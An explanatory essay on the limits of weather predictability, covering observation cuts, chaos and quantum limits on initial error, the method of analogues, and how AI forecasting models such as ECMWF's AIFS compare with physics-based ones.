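In 2025 the US National Weather Service reduced its weather balloon launches because it was short of staff. By March it had announced cuts at 11 sites, about one in nine, according to ABC News' *Experts say US weather forecasts will worsen as DOGE cuts balloon launches*. In *Will Fewer Balloon Weather Observations Mean Reduced Forecast Skill?*, Mass (2025) predicted a very small effect on forecast skill, because balloons now supply a much smaller share of the data than they once did.

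The gaps later widened. *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites* (Gerard, 2026) describes months when large parts of the central and western United States had no morning launch at the standard time. Normal launches resumed there on 1 November 2026, but gaps in Alaska continued, as far as Gerard knew. The agency maintained that its services had not suffered. Gerard calls the evidence on computer forecasts mixed and thinks the effect probably depends on the model, but he is convinced that the missing data reduced many meteorologists' confidence in their analyses.

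Comparing forecast scores before and after the cuts cannot show how the cuts affected forecasts, because some seasons are easier to forecast than others. Researchers also cannot rerun the forecasts with the missing soundings, because nobody took them. They could instead rerun forecasts from a period with full coverage, leaving out data from the same launches. Such a test should also account for an indirect benefit of balloons and dropsondes, whose direct measurements help assimilation systems correct biases in satellite data.

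### Forecasting straight from observations

Some AI systems now make forecasts without a conventional analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, a real-time prototype trained only on past observations. It processes the latest 30 hours of data one six-hour window at a time, then predicts what the instruments will measure next. It uses only some of the available instruments and can produce a forecast within minutes after the latest data arrive.

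Researchers can easily test how much observations matter by withholding some from a trained model. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) did this with ObsCast. Removing a random 30 per cent of surface stations made almost no difference to its forecasts, and removing half made them only modestly worse over 18 hours. *HealDA* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to produce the analysis. Long gaps in microwave satellite data raised the error of most variables by 5 to 10 per cent. A conventional system should lose less accuracy from such gaps, because its short forecast carries information forward from earlier observations. The ObsCast result shows that neighbouring stations and other instruments supply much of the same information, but a random half of the stations still covers the whole region, so losing every station in one area could do more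 harm.

AI may also extract more from data that weather services already have. *Prithvi-Precip* (2026) fed satellite observations directly into an AI rainfall model that also used a conventional analysis. The forecasts improved, particularly at short range and in the tropics and subtropics, so the analysis had not captured everything useful in the satellite data. This fits Craig and Selz's view that better assimilation could improve forecasts more than a better model could.

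Governments have to choose new satellite instruments years before the instruments produce any data, so researchers can't measure their value by withholding that data from a forecast. European countries spend about €3–3.5 billion a year on public Earth-observation satellite systems, according to *Building tomorrow's weather and climate observing systems* (Bormann, Healy and colleagues, 2026). To estimate what a proposed satellite would add, researchers can treat one model run as the real weather, simulate the measurements the satellite would take of it, and feed them to a second model. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) examined whether AI models could make such tests cheaper. It gave four AI models perfect values of one variable, such as temperature, partway through a forecast and checked whether they corrected the other variables. Two did so sensibly,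 even in the tropics, but the four behaved very differently, so the estimated value of a new satellite could depend heavily on which model a researcher used.

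## How small can the initial error ever be?

Weather services measure the atmosphere far less precisely than physics allows, but even the best possible instruments would leave three sources of error. Molecules in anything warm move at random, which physicists call thermal noise. Quantum mechanics prevents an object from having an exact position and an exact velocity at the same time. Small outside forces, some of which nobody can monitor, also act on every system. These errors are tiny, so their importance depends on how quickly the system amplifies them.

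### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculated how long anyone could predict a simplified game of pinball. The ball bounces between three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, which stand at least L = 5 cm apart on a flat board. The ball moves without friction and loses no energy when it bounces.

Suppose two balls set off on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart. They strike a disk at points separated by an angle dθ, as seen from its centre, and dθ is at least db/R. Because the disk is curved, they bounce off in directions that differ by 2dθ. After travelling the distance L to the next disk, they are at least 2L·dθ apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least

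2L/R = 5

An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than a disk's radius, so if one ball hits a disk at its centre, the other misses it completely. A millionfold gain in precision would add fewer than nine bounces, because 5⁹ is nearly two million.

| Initial error | Bounces until the error exceeds the disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 4 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (an atom) | 12 |
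| 10⁻¹⁷ m (roughly the quantum limit for a steel ball) | 22 |
| 10⁻³⁵ m (the Planck length) | 48 |

The Planck length is the scale below which physicists doubt that distance has any meaning.

The width of an atom is a reasonable lower limit on the initial error, because a real disk is made of vibrating atoms and at that scale has no smooth circular edge from which to calculate a bounce. Heninger argues instead that the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics rules out placing the ball more precisely than this, but the principle restricts heavy objects much less than light ones. For an 80-gram steel ball on such short flights, it allows an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ m, which is far smaller than an atom.

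Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, simulated a similar game with a single round obstacle of radius 1 m in the middle of a 4 m square table. He ran it twice from the same start, increasing the obstacle's radius by 10⁻³⁵ m for the second run. The two paths visibly separated between the 29th and 30th hits on the obstacle. He concedes that friction would stop a real ball before then.

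### Quantum uncertainty in billiards and coin tosses

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated when quantum uncertainty takes over in a collection of colliding balls. Fixing a ball's position more sharply makes its velocity less certain, and this blurs its position by the next collision. The best compromise leaves an error of

Δb = 2√(ħl/(mv))

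where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, l is the average distance between collisions, m is the ball's mass and v is its speed. Each collision multiplies the error by about 1 + 2l/r, where r is the ball's radius. The error therefore reaches the size of a ball after n collisions:

n = ln(r/Δb) / ln(1 + 2l/r)

| System | Radius r (m) | Smallest error Δb (m) | Collisions n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air molecules | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | Below 1 |
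| Water molecules at body temperature | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Below 1 |
| Billiard balls | 0.029 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 1 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 25 |

In air, the error is already 18 times a molecule's radius before the first collision, so even perfect knowledge of the quantum state would not determine which molecules collide. The result for billiards is less certain, because the calculation assumes that the balls behave like gas molecules and never slow down.

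Albrecht and Phillips also argue that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin, giving a coin toss as an example. Nerve signals vary in timing by about a millisecond, which they attribute to channels in nerve cells that open and close randomly as surrounding water molecules jostle them. If the hand's movement and the flick each contribute 5 m/s, and the coin is 1 cm wide, this timing error changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to switch heads and tails.

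They call this a plausibility argument and admit to leaving out significant factors. Their numbers also imply a very unusual toss, with the coin spinning more than 600 times a second and rising about five metres. For a coin spinning 40 times a second, the same timing error would change the coin's rotation by only about 0.03 of a turn. The calculation therefore does not show that quantum uncertainty determines the result of ordinary coin tosses, though it may do so for some tosses.

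### Masses too far away to monitor

In 1914 the French mathematician Émile Borel argued that moving a gram of matter by a centimetre, as far away as the stars or farther, would soon make the paths of gas molecules on Earth unpredictable. A rough calculation supports him. If the gram is four light years away, moving it changes its pull on neighbouring molecules almost equally, so only the difference in pull matters. Before the next collision, this difference shifts one molecule relative to another by about 10⁻¹⁰⁸ m.

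Givental estimates that an air molecule collides about five billion times a second, and that each collision multiplies an error by up to about 300. At that rate, the shift would grow into an error the size of a molecule after 40 collisions, which take less than ten billionths of a second. He thinks the true factor is several times smaller and uses ten to be cautious, in which case the growth would take about 100 collisions, or 20 billionths of a second.

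The physicist Michael Berry later replaced the gram with a single electron at the edge of the visible universe, an example he credited to Boris Chirikov. He found that the electron's gravity would make molecular motion unpredictable after about 60 collisions. According to Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards*, Berry also found that after six or seven collisions between billiard balls, a player would have to allow for the gravity of the people standing around the table. By these estimates, the gravity of bystanders limits the prediction slightly sooner than quantum uncertainty does.

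A billiards player could in principle account for the spectators' gravity by weighing them and tracking where they stand. This doesn't work for distant matter, because changes in gravity travel at the speed of light, and no signal that a mass has moved can arrive before the change in its pull. The forecaster would have to predict the mass's motion as well.

These calculations assume that classical mechanics still applies to a shift of 10⁻¹⁰⁸ m, far below the Planck length. They make no practical difference for air, because quantum uncertainty already prevents anyone from predicting which molecules will collide. They do show that no gas is isolated enough for a forecaster to calculate its molecules' paths from the gas alone, although forecasting only the pressure doesn't require those paths.

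### Thermal noise in turbulent air

Molecular errors become a problem for weather forecasters only if the air carries them up to larger scales. In 1979 the mathematical physicist David Ruelle estimated how long thermal noise takes to disturb the smallest eddies in a turbulent fluid. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, give his estimate as

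t ≈ √(ν/ε) · ln(1/√θ)

Here ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density, ε is the rate at which each kilogram of fluid turns kinetic energy into heat, and θ is the ratio of the energy of thermal motion to that of the smallest eddies. The quantity √(ν/ε) is roughly the time those eddies take to turn over. The estimate is therefore the simple horizon formula, with thermal motion as the initial error and the speed of the smallest eddies as the tolerance.

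In the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, the smallest eddies are about half a millimetre across and turn over in about 0.02 seconds. For θ of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, the formula gives 0.17 seconds. The disturbance then spreads to larger and larger eddies, as in Lorenz's 1969 argument.

Bandak and colleagues tested whether thermal noise affects the largest scales of the flow. Its strength relative to the large-scale flow in this layer of air is only 2.6 × 10⁻³⁹, which seems to justify leaving it out of the equations. Simulations of nearly incompressible flow with thermal noise have reached a Reynolds number, which measures how far a flow's momentum outweighs its viscosity, of only about 500, compared with about 200 million for this layer.

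They therefore used a shell model, which replaces the flow with one complex number for each size of eddy. Each size, or shell, is half the one above and exchanges energy only with the two nearest shells on either side. The model reproduces the transfer of energy from large eddies to small ones, but it does not represent position, so it cannot contain a storm or a vortex at a particular place.

They ran the model many times from exactly the same state, changing only the random thermal noise. An eddy size counted as randomised once the variance between runs had reached half its saturation level. For eddies larger than about 10 cm, this took

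t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the eddy's size. This is 3.4 times the eddy's turnover time. With their values for the lowest kilometre of air, the formula gives these times:

| Eddy size | Time for thermal noise to randomise it |
|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2 seconds |
| 1 m | 10 seconds |
| 10 m | 46 seconds |
| 100 m | 3.6 minutes |
| 1 km | 17 minutes |

The strength of the noise affects only the first fraction of a second. By Ruelle's formula, making the thermal energy a million times smaller would add about 0.13 seconds to the 17 minutes.

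### Randomness that remains as the noise vanishes

In an ordinary chaotic system, the future is predictable up to any chosen date if the noise is weak enough. Bandak and colleagues found that in their model, outcomes stay random even as the Reynolds number rises and the noise shrinks, with probabilities that no longer depend on the noise. They call this spontaneous stochasticity.

A single equation shows how this can happen:

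dx/dt = x^(1/3)

If x starts at exactly zero, it may stay there forever, or it may follow x = (2t/3)^(3/2) or the same curve with a minus sign. All three satisfy the equation, so one starting state has several possible futures. Raising the starting value to 10⁻⁶ takes x to 0.5445 by time 1, and raising it to only 10⁻¹² takes x to 0.5443. Lowering it by the same amounts gives the same results with a minus sign. The outcome therefore depends on the direction of the initial error and hardly at all on its size. Under exponential growth, the smaller error would have produced a result a million times smaller.

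The cube root makes the relative growth rate of x increase without limit as x approaches zero. Turbulence has the same property, because the speed of an eddy is proportional to the cube root of its size. Viscosity normally sets a smallest eddy size. As the Reynolds number goes to infinity, that size goes to zero and the Euler equations for flow without viscosity apply. Those equations can have many solutions from one starting state.

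In the simulations, Bandak and colleagues raised the Reynolds number from about 6 million to 100 million. As they did, the distribution of velocities at one eddy size settled into a fixed form, which was the same for two kinds of noise. The noise acting directly on eddies of that size was at least 10,000 times too weak to explain the spread in velocities. Without noise, every run at a given Reynolds number gave the same velocity, and this velocity did not settle toward a fixed value as the Reynolds number rose.

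The order of the limits matters because removing the noise entirely at any fixed Reynolds number (Re) makes the model deterministic again. The outcomes stay random only if the noise shrinks slowly enough as Re grows. Bandak and colleagues put the threshold at about e^(−√Re), and thermal noise is far above it.

Mathematicians have proved parts of this picture. For certain rough starting states, the Euler equations have infinitely many solutions, even counting only those that lose energy as real turbulence does. In a simplified model of particles drifting in a rough random flow, the paths remain random as the noise on the particles goes to zero. They have also proved spontaneous stochasticity for some toy systems with many scales. For real fluids, the evidence comes from the shell model, and Bandak and colleagues describe the question as open.

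The simulations also began from states that were already rough at every scale, whereas a smooth flow would first need time to develop small eddies. The model represents three-dimensional turbulence only up to about a kilometre across, so it does not by itself give a predictability horizon for continental weather.

### Three bodies and the Planck length

Even without a fluid, gravity can amplify tiny errors. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated 1,212 groups of three equal masses released from rest. The three bodies swing around each other until one escapes. The researchers then reversed all the velocities and ran the simulations backward. Newton's laws work equally well forward and backward in time, so the bodies should return to where they began unless the system has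 amplified the computer's errors too much.

At ordinary computer precision, about half the systems failed to return. The fraction that failed fell very slowly as the numerical error per step, ε, shrank:

fraction failing ≈ 1.4 × ε^0.029

Each extra digit of precision fixed only about 6.5 per cent of the systems that still failed to return to their starting state. The researchers applied this rule to three black holes, each a million times as heavy as the Sun and about three light years from the others. Up to 5 per cent of such systems would need errors smaller than the Planck length to return to their starting state.

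Those systems had no overall rotation. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023) found that typical rotating systems last longer and amplify errors faster. The share that is unpredictable even when the initial error is no larger than the Planck length rose to about 30 per cent for black holes and about 50 per cent for smaller systems such as triple asteroids.

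These percentages rest on the assumption that the Planck length is a real limit on precision, which no experiment has shown. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart point out that the pull of other bodies in the universe usually disturbs a system by more than a Planck length. This pull would therefore usually end the forecast sooner than a Planck-length error would.

Many three-body systems are not chaotic. In *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos*, Trani, Leigh and colleagues (2024) simulated a million encounters between a pair of orbiting bodies and a third. They found that between 28 and 84 per cent of the possible starting states lead to regular, non-chaotic paths, depending on the set-up. In these cases the group usually breaks up after one close encounter, before errors have time to grow, so the same body escapes even if the starting state changes slightly.

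### When microscopic errors stay small

A microscopic error becomes visible only if the system amplifies it for long enough. Friction can end the motion first, as it does in billiards. In a slow, smooth flow, viscosity damps small disturbances, so thermal noise never reaches the larger scales. Errors grow slowly on regular orbits, and Givental calculates that one near the Planck scale would remain microscopic over the age of the universe.

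Even on an unstable path, the events that amplify errors may be so rare that a tiny error takes a very long time to become large. Givental considers 3I/ATLAS, a comet from interstellar space that passed close to the Sun. One such encounter can multiply a tiny error in its path by about 10¹⁵, but the expected time until another is longer than the age of the universe. More distant stars deflect the comet slightly about every 20 million years. He estimates that about 30 of these weak encounters, over 600 million years, would turn a quantum error of 10⁻¹⁶ m into one as large as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. This is an upper estimate of the growth rate, because he chose the passing distance that maximises it.

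A further doubt is that quantum systems may not amplify errors as classical ones do. Heninger assumes that a quantum pinball's wave packet, the range of positions where the ball might be found, widens at the classical rate. He considers this obvious but says he had difficulty finding a proof. Albrecht and Phillips also calculate the growth of quantum uncertainty classically.

Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, explains that an isolated quantum system confined to a limited region cannot be chaotic in the long run. Its energy can take only certain separate values, which makes its motion a combination of regular oscillations. Classical chaos draws possible states out into ever finer filaments, but quantum mechanics blurs any detail smaller than Planck's constant allows. This suppresses the chaos after a time of roughly

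T ≈ (1/λ) ln(J/h)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, J is the size of the system's motion (for a rotating body, its angular momentum) and h is Planck's constant.

Berry applies this to Hyperion, a moon of Saturn that tumbles chaotically with a Lyapunov time of about 100 days. Its J/h is about 10⁵⁸, so its tumbling would become regular after 37 years if it were isolated. But sunlight constantly strikes Hyperion, and even one photon disturbs its quantum state enough to destroy the interference that would suppress the chaos. Berry therefore calls it misleading to say that chaos amplifies quantum uncertainty, since the chaos survives only because of outside disturbances.

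The suppression would come too late to help a forecaster anyway. According to the simple horizon formula, even the sharpest starting state quantum mechanics allows would spread over all of Hyperion's possible orientations in about 18 years, half the time the chaos would take to stop.

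## How much past data does it take to forecast without equations?

A forecaster without equations can look for a past time when the world was in nearly the same state and assume that what happened next will happen again. *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) reports that weather forecasters mostly worked this way until the First World War, relying on their memory of similar weather maps. In 1922 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson criticised the practice and argued for solving the equations of motion instead. Maxwell had already pointed out that even if the same causes always have the same effects, the same causes never recur, so a forecaster has to hope that similar causes have similar effects.

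### The method of analogues

Lorenz turned the idea into a procedure. The forecaster first chooses a measure of distance between two states, such as the root-mean-square difference between two pressure maps. The next step is to search the archive for the past state nearest to the present one, ignoring the last few days, which resemble today only because the weather has had no time to change. If the present is state number M and the best match is state number k, the forecast for T steps ahead is whatever followed the match:

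forecast of x(M + T) = x(k + T)

A forecaster without equations can find a past state close to the present one, called an analogue, and use what happened next as the forecast. The real system produced that outcome, so the forecast contains no model error as long as the system's rules have not changed since. The mismatch ε between the analogue and the present state acts as an initial error, so in a chaotic system the forecast horizon is (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent and Δ is the largest acceptable error.

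Forecasters now usually combine a few dozen analogues instead of relying on one. Averaging their sequels reduces the effect of measurement noise, but it also brings in worse matches. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability Distributions for Analog-To-Target Distances*, calculated how much worse. In an archive of L independent states from a system of dimension d, the distance to the kth-best match is roughly proportional to

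(k/L)^(1/d)

The thirtieth-closest match is about 5.5 times as far away as the closest in two dimensions, but only 1.25 times as far in 15 dimensions, where nearly all the matches are about equally poor.

A forecaster can also correct for the mismatch with local linear regression, which fits a formula relating the analogues' starting states to what followed them, then applies it to the present state.

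### Lorenz's search for a match

Lorenz tried the method on the real atmosphere in *Atmospheric predictability as revealed by naturally occurring analogues* (1969). He used five years of twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere, showing the heights of three pressure levels at about 1,000 points. He compared maps from similar dates in different years, because the atmosphere behaves differently from season to season. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

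Lorenz wanted the analogues mainly to measure how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere without relying on a model. The differences between the most similar pairs of states grew at a rate that would double them in about eight days. Large differences grow more slowly than small ones, so he extrapolated to very small errors and got a doubling time of about 2.5 days, half the five days that the 1966 panel had used. Under the growth law he later applied to ECMWF's forecasts, the gap between eight days and 2.5 implies that even the best pairs differed by about two-thirds as much as two states picked at random.

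### Why a good match takes 10³⁰ years

In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool explained why Lorenz's search failed. Suppose the state of the atmosphere has N independent dimensions, and let α be the chance that two random states agree closely enough in any one of them. The chance that they agree in all N is α^N. The chance of finding at least one match in an archive of L independent states is then

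1 − (1 − α^N)^L

For this to reach 95 per cent, L must be at least

L = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α^N) ≈ 3/α^N

The required archive therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For illustration, the table uses a one-in-five chance of agreement in each dimension and 20 independent states a year from the right season.

| Independent dimensions | Independent states needed | Length of archive |
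|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 4 years |
| 3 | 375 | 19 years |
| 5 | 9,400 | 470 years |
| 10 | 29 million | 1.5 million years |
| 20 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹³ years |
| 44 | 1.7 × 10³¹ | About 10³⁰ years |

Van den Dool estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find two weather maps that match to within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. The climate would also change long before the archive was complete, so old states would stop being valid analogues.

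Requiring a closer match makes the wait much longer. Halving the tolerance roughly halves α, which multiplies the wait by 8 in three dimensions and by about 18 trillion in 44 dimensions.

The same result follows from Kac's lemma, a theorem about recurrence that the mathematician Mark Kac proved in 1947. Call the set of states that would count as a match the target region, and let μ be the fraction of time the system spends there. In a long record of M steps, the system is in the region about μM times, so the average gap between visits is M/(μM), or

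mean recurrence time = 1/μ

If μ is α^N, the average wait is 1/α^N steps. Van den Dool's figure is three times as long because he required a 95 per cent chance of a match. The average can also be misleading, since waits vary greatly and some states recur much less often than others.

Cecconi and colleagues use Kac's lemma to argue that a forecaster without equations is limited mainly by the number of dimensions, and much less by chaos. On an attractor of dimension D and overall size S, finding a past state within ε of the present one takes about (S/ε)^D past states. They tested this on two chaotic versions of Lorenz's 1996 model, a ring of variables that stand for the weather at points around a circle of latitude. When the attractor had dimension 3.1, an archive of ten million states contained matches to within about a ten-thousandth of the attractor's size. When it had dimension 6.6, an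 equally large archive contained nothing much closer than a hundredth. A chain of oscillators with unrelated frequencies is not chaotic, but the time it takes to return close to an earlier state still grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

Chaos still determines how long a match remains useful once the forecaster has found one. If the tolerance is about the size of the attractor, combining the archive formula with the horizon formula gives

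T ≈ ln M/(λD)

where M is the number of past states. In Lorenz's three-variable system, an archive ten times longer extends the forecast by about 1.2 time units, half as much as measurements ten times more precise would for a forecaster with the equations. In 44 dimensions, the tenfold archive improves the best match by only about 5 per cent.

The dimension at which the search becomes hopeless varies. *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) puts the limit at about five or six for a related method that reconstructs the state from a single series. *Contraction versus Recurrence* (2026) gives about 20 for systems that combine analogues with data assimilation. In Platzer and colleagues' experiments on the ring model, raising the dimension from about 8 to 12 required an archive 100 times longer to cover the attractor equally densely. Even then, forecast errors were 15 to 40 per cent of the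 typical distance between two random states.

### Where analogues still work

Analogues can work well if the forecaster needs to match only a few dimensions. A 12-hour forecast for one place depends mainly on the weather within about 900 km, and a 30-year archive usually contains several good matches for an area of that size. Analogues become less useful at longer range because weather can arrive from farther away. Doubling the lead time doubles the radius and quadruples the area, which multiplies the number of dimensions to match.

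Ignoring small, fast motions has a similar effect. Cecconi and colleagues ran a version of the ring model in which each slow variable was coupled to ten faster, smaller ones. The whole system had a dimension of about 10, but the effective dimension was only about 3 for matches too coarse to register the fast variables. Analogues that matched the full state poorly could therefore still predict the slow variables.

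They use the same idea to explain why past records predict tides so well. Turbulence in the water has a huge number of dimensions, but the water level has an effective dimension of only three or four. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin and George Darwin calculated tide tables by fitting 10 or 20 regular oscillations to past measurements at each port. The frequencies came from the known motions of the Moon and Sun, so the forecasts did not rely on past data alone.

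For seasonal forecasts, van den Dool used constructed analogues, which are combinations of past states weighted to resemble the present as closely as possible. The forecast applies the same weights to what followed each of those states. Van den Dool's *Constructed Analogue Prediction of the East Central Tropical Pacific SST* uses the method to forecast the sea temperatures that define El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. According to the NOAA Climate Prediction Center's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model*, each state consists of the strengths of five global sea-temperature patterns in four successive three-month periods. Because each state has only 20 numbers, a few decades of past years are enough to build a close match even if no single year is close.

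The method combines past states and forecasts the same combination of the states that followed them. This works only if the system behaves almost linearly, which is a much better approximation for ocean temperatures over a season than for storms over a week.

Single past cases are much less reliable guides to El Niño. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article on a US government climate site, follows six earlier cases that resembled conditions when it was written. One of them, which began late in 1986, reached moderate strength and continued into a second, stronger year. The article warns against predicting another two-year event from this case because there have been so few.

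Forecasters also use analogues to correct physical models. Hamill and Whitaker (2006) describe running one unchanged model over many past dates, finding old forecasts that resemble today's forecast, and using their errors to adjust today's forecast. The old forecasts need to resemble today's only near the place of interest. Analogues can fill gaps in old records, as when Debrie, Demaeyer and Vannitsem reconstructed hourly rainfall across Belgium from 1940 to 2016 at a resolution of 1 km.

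A neural network can improve the search for analogues by learning which differences between states matter. In *Optimizing Seasonal-To-Decadal Analog Forecasts With a Learned Spatially-Weighted Mask* (2023), Rader and Barnes trained a network to weight each point on the globe by how much it helps predict whether two climate states will develop alike. In tests on simulated climates, analogues chosen with these weights gave better forecasts of El Niño and North Atlantic temperatures than analogues chosen with equal weights.

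### Why a learned rule needs far less data

AI weather models now rival the best physics-based ones after training on about 40 years of data, far less than 10³⁰ years. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for the gap. One is that the training data omit small, fast motions, which the next section covers. Another is that the old estimates relied on assumptions, for example about the dimension of the attractor. The rest concern how the models learn.

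The 10³⁰-year estimate applies to a forecaster who finds the most similar past state and predicts whatever followed it. A neural network fits a smooth rule that predicts the state some hours ahead from the current one, and applies that rule repeatedly. Because the rule is smooth, it can fill in the gaps between past states. If neighbouring states in an archive are a distance ε apart, copying from the nearest one leaves an error proportional to ε, while fitting a straight line through the neighbours leaves an error proportional to ε². With exact data, a linear fit to M states is therefore roughly as accurate as copying from an archive of M² states, and its forecasts last about twice as long as those made by copying from the same M states.

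Knowing more about the form of the rule saves even more data. In Lorenz's three-variable system, each rate of change is a quadratic formula in X, Y and Z, which has at most ten coefficients. A forecaster who guessed this form could calculate the coefficients of all three formulas from ten exact measurements of the state and its rate of change, provided the ten states were different enough. The resulting equations would also work for states the system had never visited. A neural network assumes a less specific form, so it needs more examples, but it doesn't need the present state to have occurred before.

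A learned rule can also exploit the fact that distant places do not affect each other immediately. In the ring model, each variable's rate of change depends only on its own value and those of three nearby variables. If the ring has 40 variables, and two random states have a one-in-five chance of agreeing in each, matching the whole ring takes about 5⁴⁰, or 10²⁸, independent snapshots. Matching four neighbouring values takes about 5⁴, or 625, examples. Because the same rule applies all around the ring, each snapshot supplies 40 examples, so about 16 snapshots are enough.

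The Earth is less uniform than the ring because mountains and coastlines change the local rules, but much of the physics is the same everywhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that AI weather models learn from similar events in other regions, including a study of the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024. A 40-year archive can therefore be much more informative than its length suggests. But nobody has yet derived how much data an AI weather model needs for a given accuracy, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe as an open problem.

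Most of these models still rely on equations indirectly, because they train on reanalysis. Those 40 years of weather maps come partly from a physical model, which filled in places and variables that nobody measured. ECMWF's AI-DOP prototype makes useful forecasts after training only on observations, so this help is not strictly necessary.

### Results on chaotic test systems

Researchers often test learned rules on simulated chaotic systems, where they can generate as much exact data as they like. They report the horizon in Lyapunov times, which makes fast and slow systems comparable. Over n Lyapunov times, a small error in the forecast grows by a factor of about eⁿ.

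An influential early result used a reservoir computer, a neural network whose internal connections are random and never change. At each step it updates a long list of internal values r from the latest observation u:

r(t + 1) = tanh(A r(t) + B u(t))

predicted u(t + 1) = C r(t + 1)

A and B are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only C, using a single linear regression. To forecast further ahead, the researcher feeds each prediction back in as the next observation.

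Pathak, Hunt and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Free Prediction of Large Spatiotemporally Chaotic Systems from Data*, applied reservoir computing to the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes the irregular flickering of a flame front. They divided the front into short segments and gave each its own reservoir, which received data only from that segment and its immediate surroundings. The forecasts stayed close to the true solution for about eight Lyapunov times. In that time a small error grows about 3,000-fold, so the learned rule had to be accurate to within a few parts in 10,000. This division let them forecast an attractor with far too many dimensions for analogues.

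*Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems with few variables. With plenty of data, large general-purpose neural networks did best, and their forecasts stayed accurate for up to about two dozen Lyapunov times. With less data, methods designed around dynamics, such as reservoir computers, did better.

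Forecasts of two dozen Lyapunov times are longer than earlier methods achieved, but they are consistent with the horizon formula. An error grows by a factor of about 26 billion in that time, so the starting state and the learned rule typically must be accurate to ten or eleven digits. Simulations can supply data that precise, but weather instruments cannot. The results therefore show how small model error can become when a network learns from nearly perfect data, but they do not imply that forecasts from real measurements would reach a similar horizon.

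More recent models need no training on the system they forecast. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained *Panda* on about 20,000 simulated chaotic systems, which they generated with an evolutionary search. Panda can forecast an unfamiliar system from a short stretch of its data. It also made forecasts for systems that vary across space, although its training examples had only a few variables each.

Pretrained models may forecast a new system without having worked out its rule. In *Context parroting* (2025), Zhang and Gilpin found that general-purpose pretrained forecasters often use the method of analogues: they find an earlier passage in the data that resembles the latest one and copy what followed. A simple program that did only this outscored leading pretrained models on a range of systems, including chaotic ones and turbulence, with a tiny fraction of the computation. How quickly its forecasts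 improved with more data depended on the dimension of the attractor, as Kac's lemma implies. A pretrained model that only copies therefore needs exponentially more data from the new system as the dimension rises, however many other systems it saw in training.

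## Have AI weather models moved the limit?

AI weather models have extended useful forecasts by up to about a day, which moves the practical limit but not necessarily the intrinsic one. In February 2025 ECMWF began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) alongside its physics-based model, and it added an AI ensemble that July. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that the AI forecasts beat the physics-based ones for most quantities, with errors typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller in the medium range. Rainfall forecasts are about 10 per cent better, which is equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time.

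*Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that AI improved forecasts of the temperature two metres above the ground by 10 to 15 per cent. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts of that temperature have improved by about 1 per cent a year, so AI added a decade or more of normal progress at once. But the AI model does worse in mountainous areas. One likely reason is its coarser grid, which is 31 km, against 9 km for the physics-based model (ECMWF, *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*).

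An improvement of this size is compatible with a two-week limit. Craig and Selz estimate that a perfect model would extend the horizon by a day and a half even with today's starting data, so reduced model error could explain the AI models' entire gain.

The advantage is less clear at longer range. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes experimental AI forecasts for two to six weeks ahead, which match the physics-based ensemble in overall skill. By one measure, they follow the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow pattern of tropical storms, about eight days longer than the ensemble does. But ECMWF still expects a forecast to lose most of the information in its starting state after about two weeks.

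### Record-breaking weather

AI models are weakest at predicting extremes. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based model does, but it makes the storms too weak. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern for Typhoon Saola in 2023, when two other AI models gave broadly realistic tracks for the first few days but predicted the storm's intensity poorly. This is partly because most such models train on ERA5, an ECMWF reanalysis that also underestimates the intensity of cyclones. A small statistical model that took the AI forecasts as input recovered much of the missing skill for maximum wind speed.

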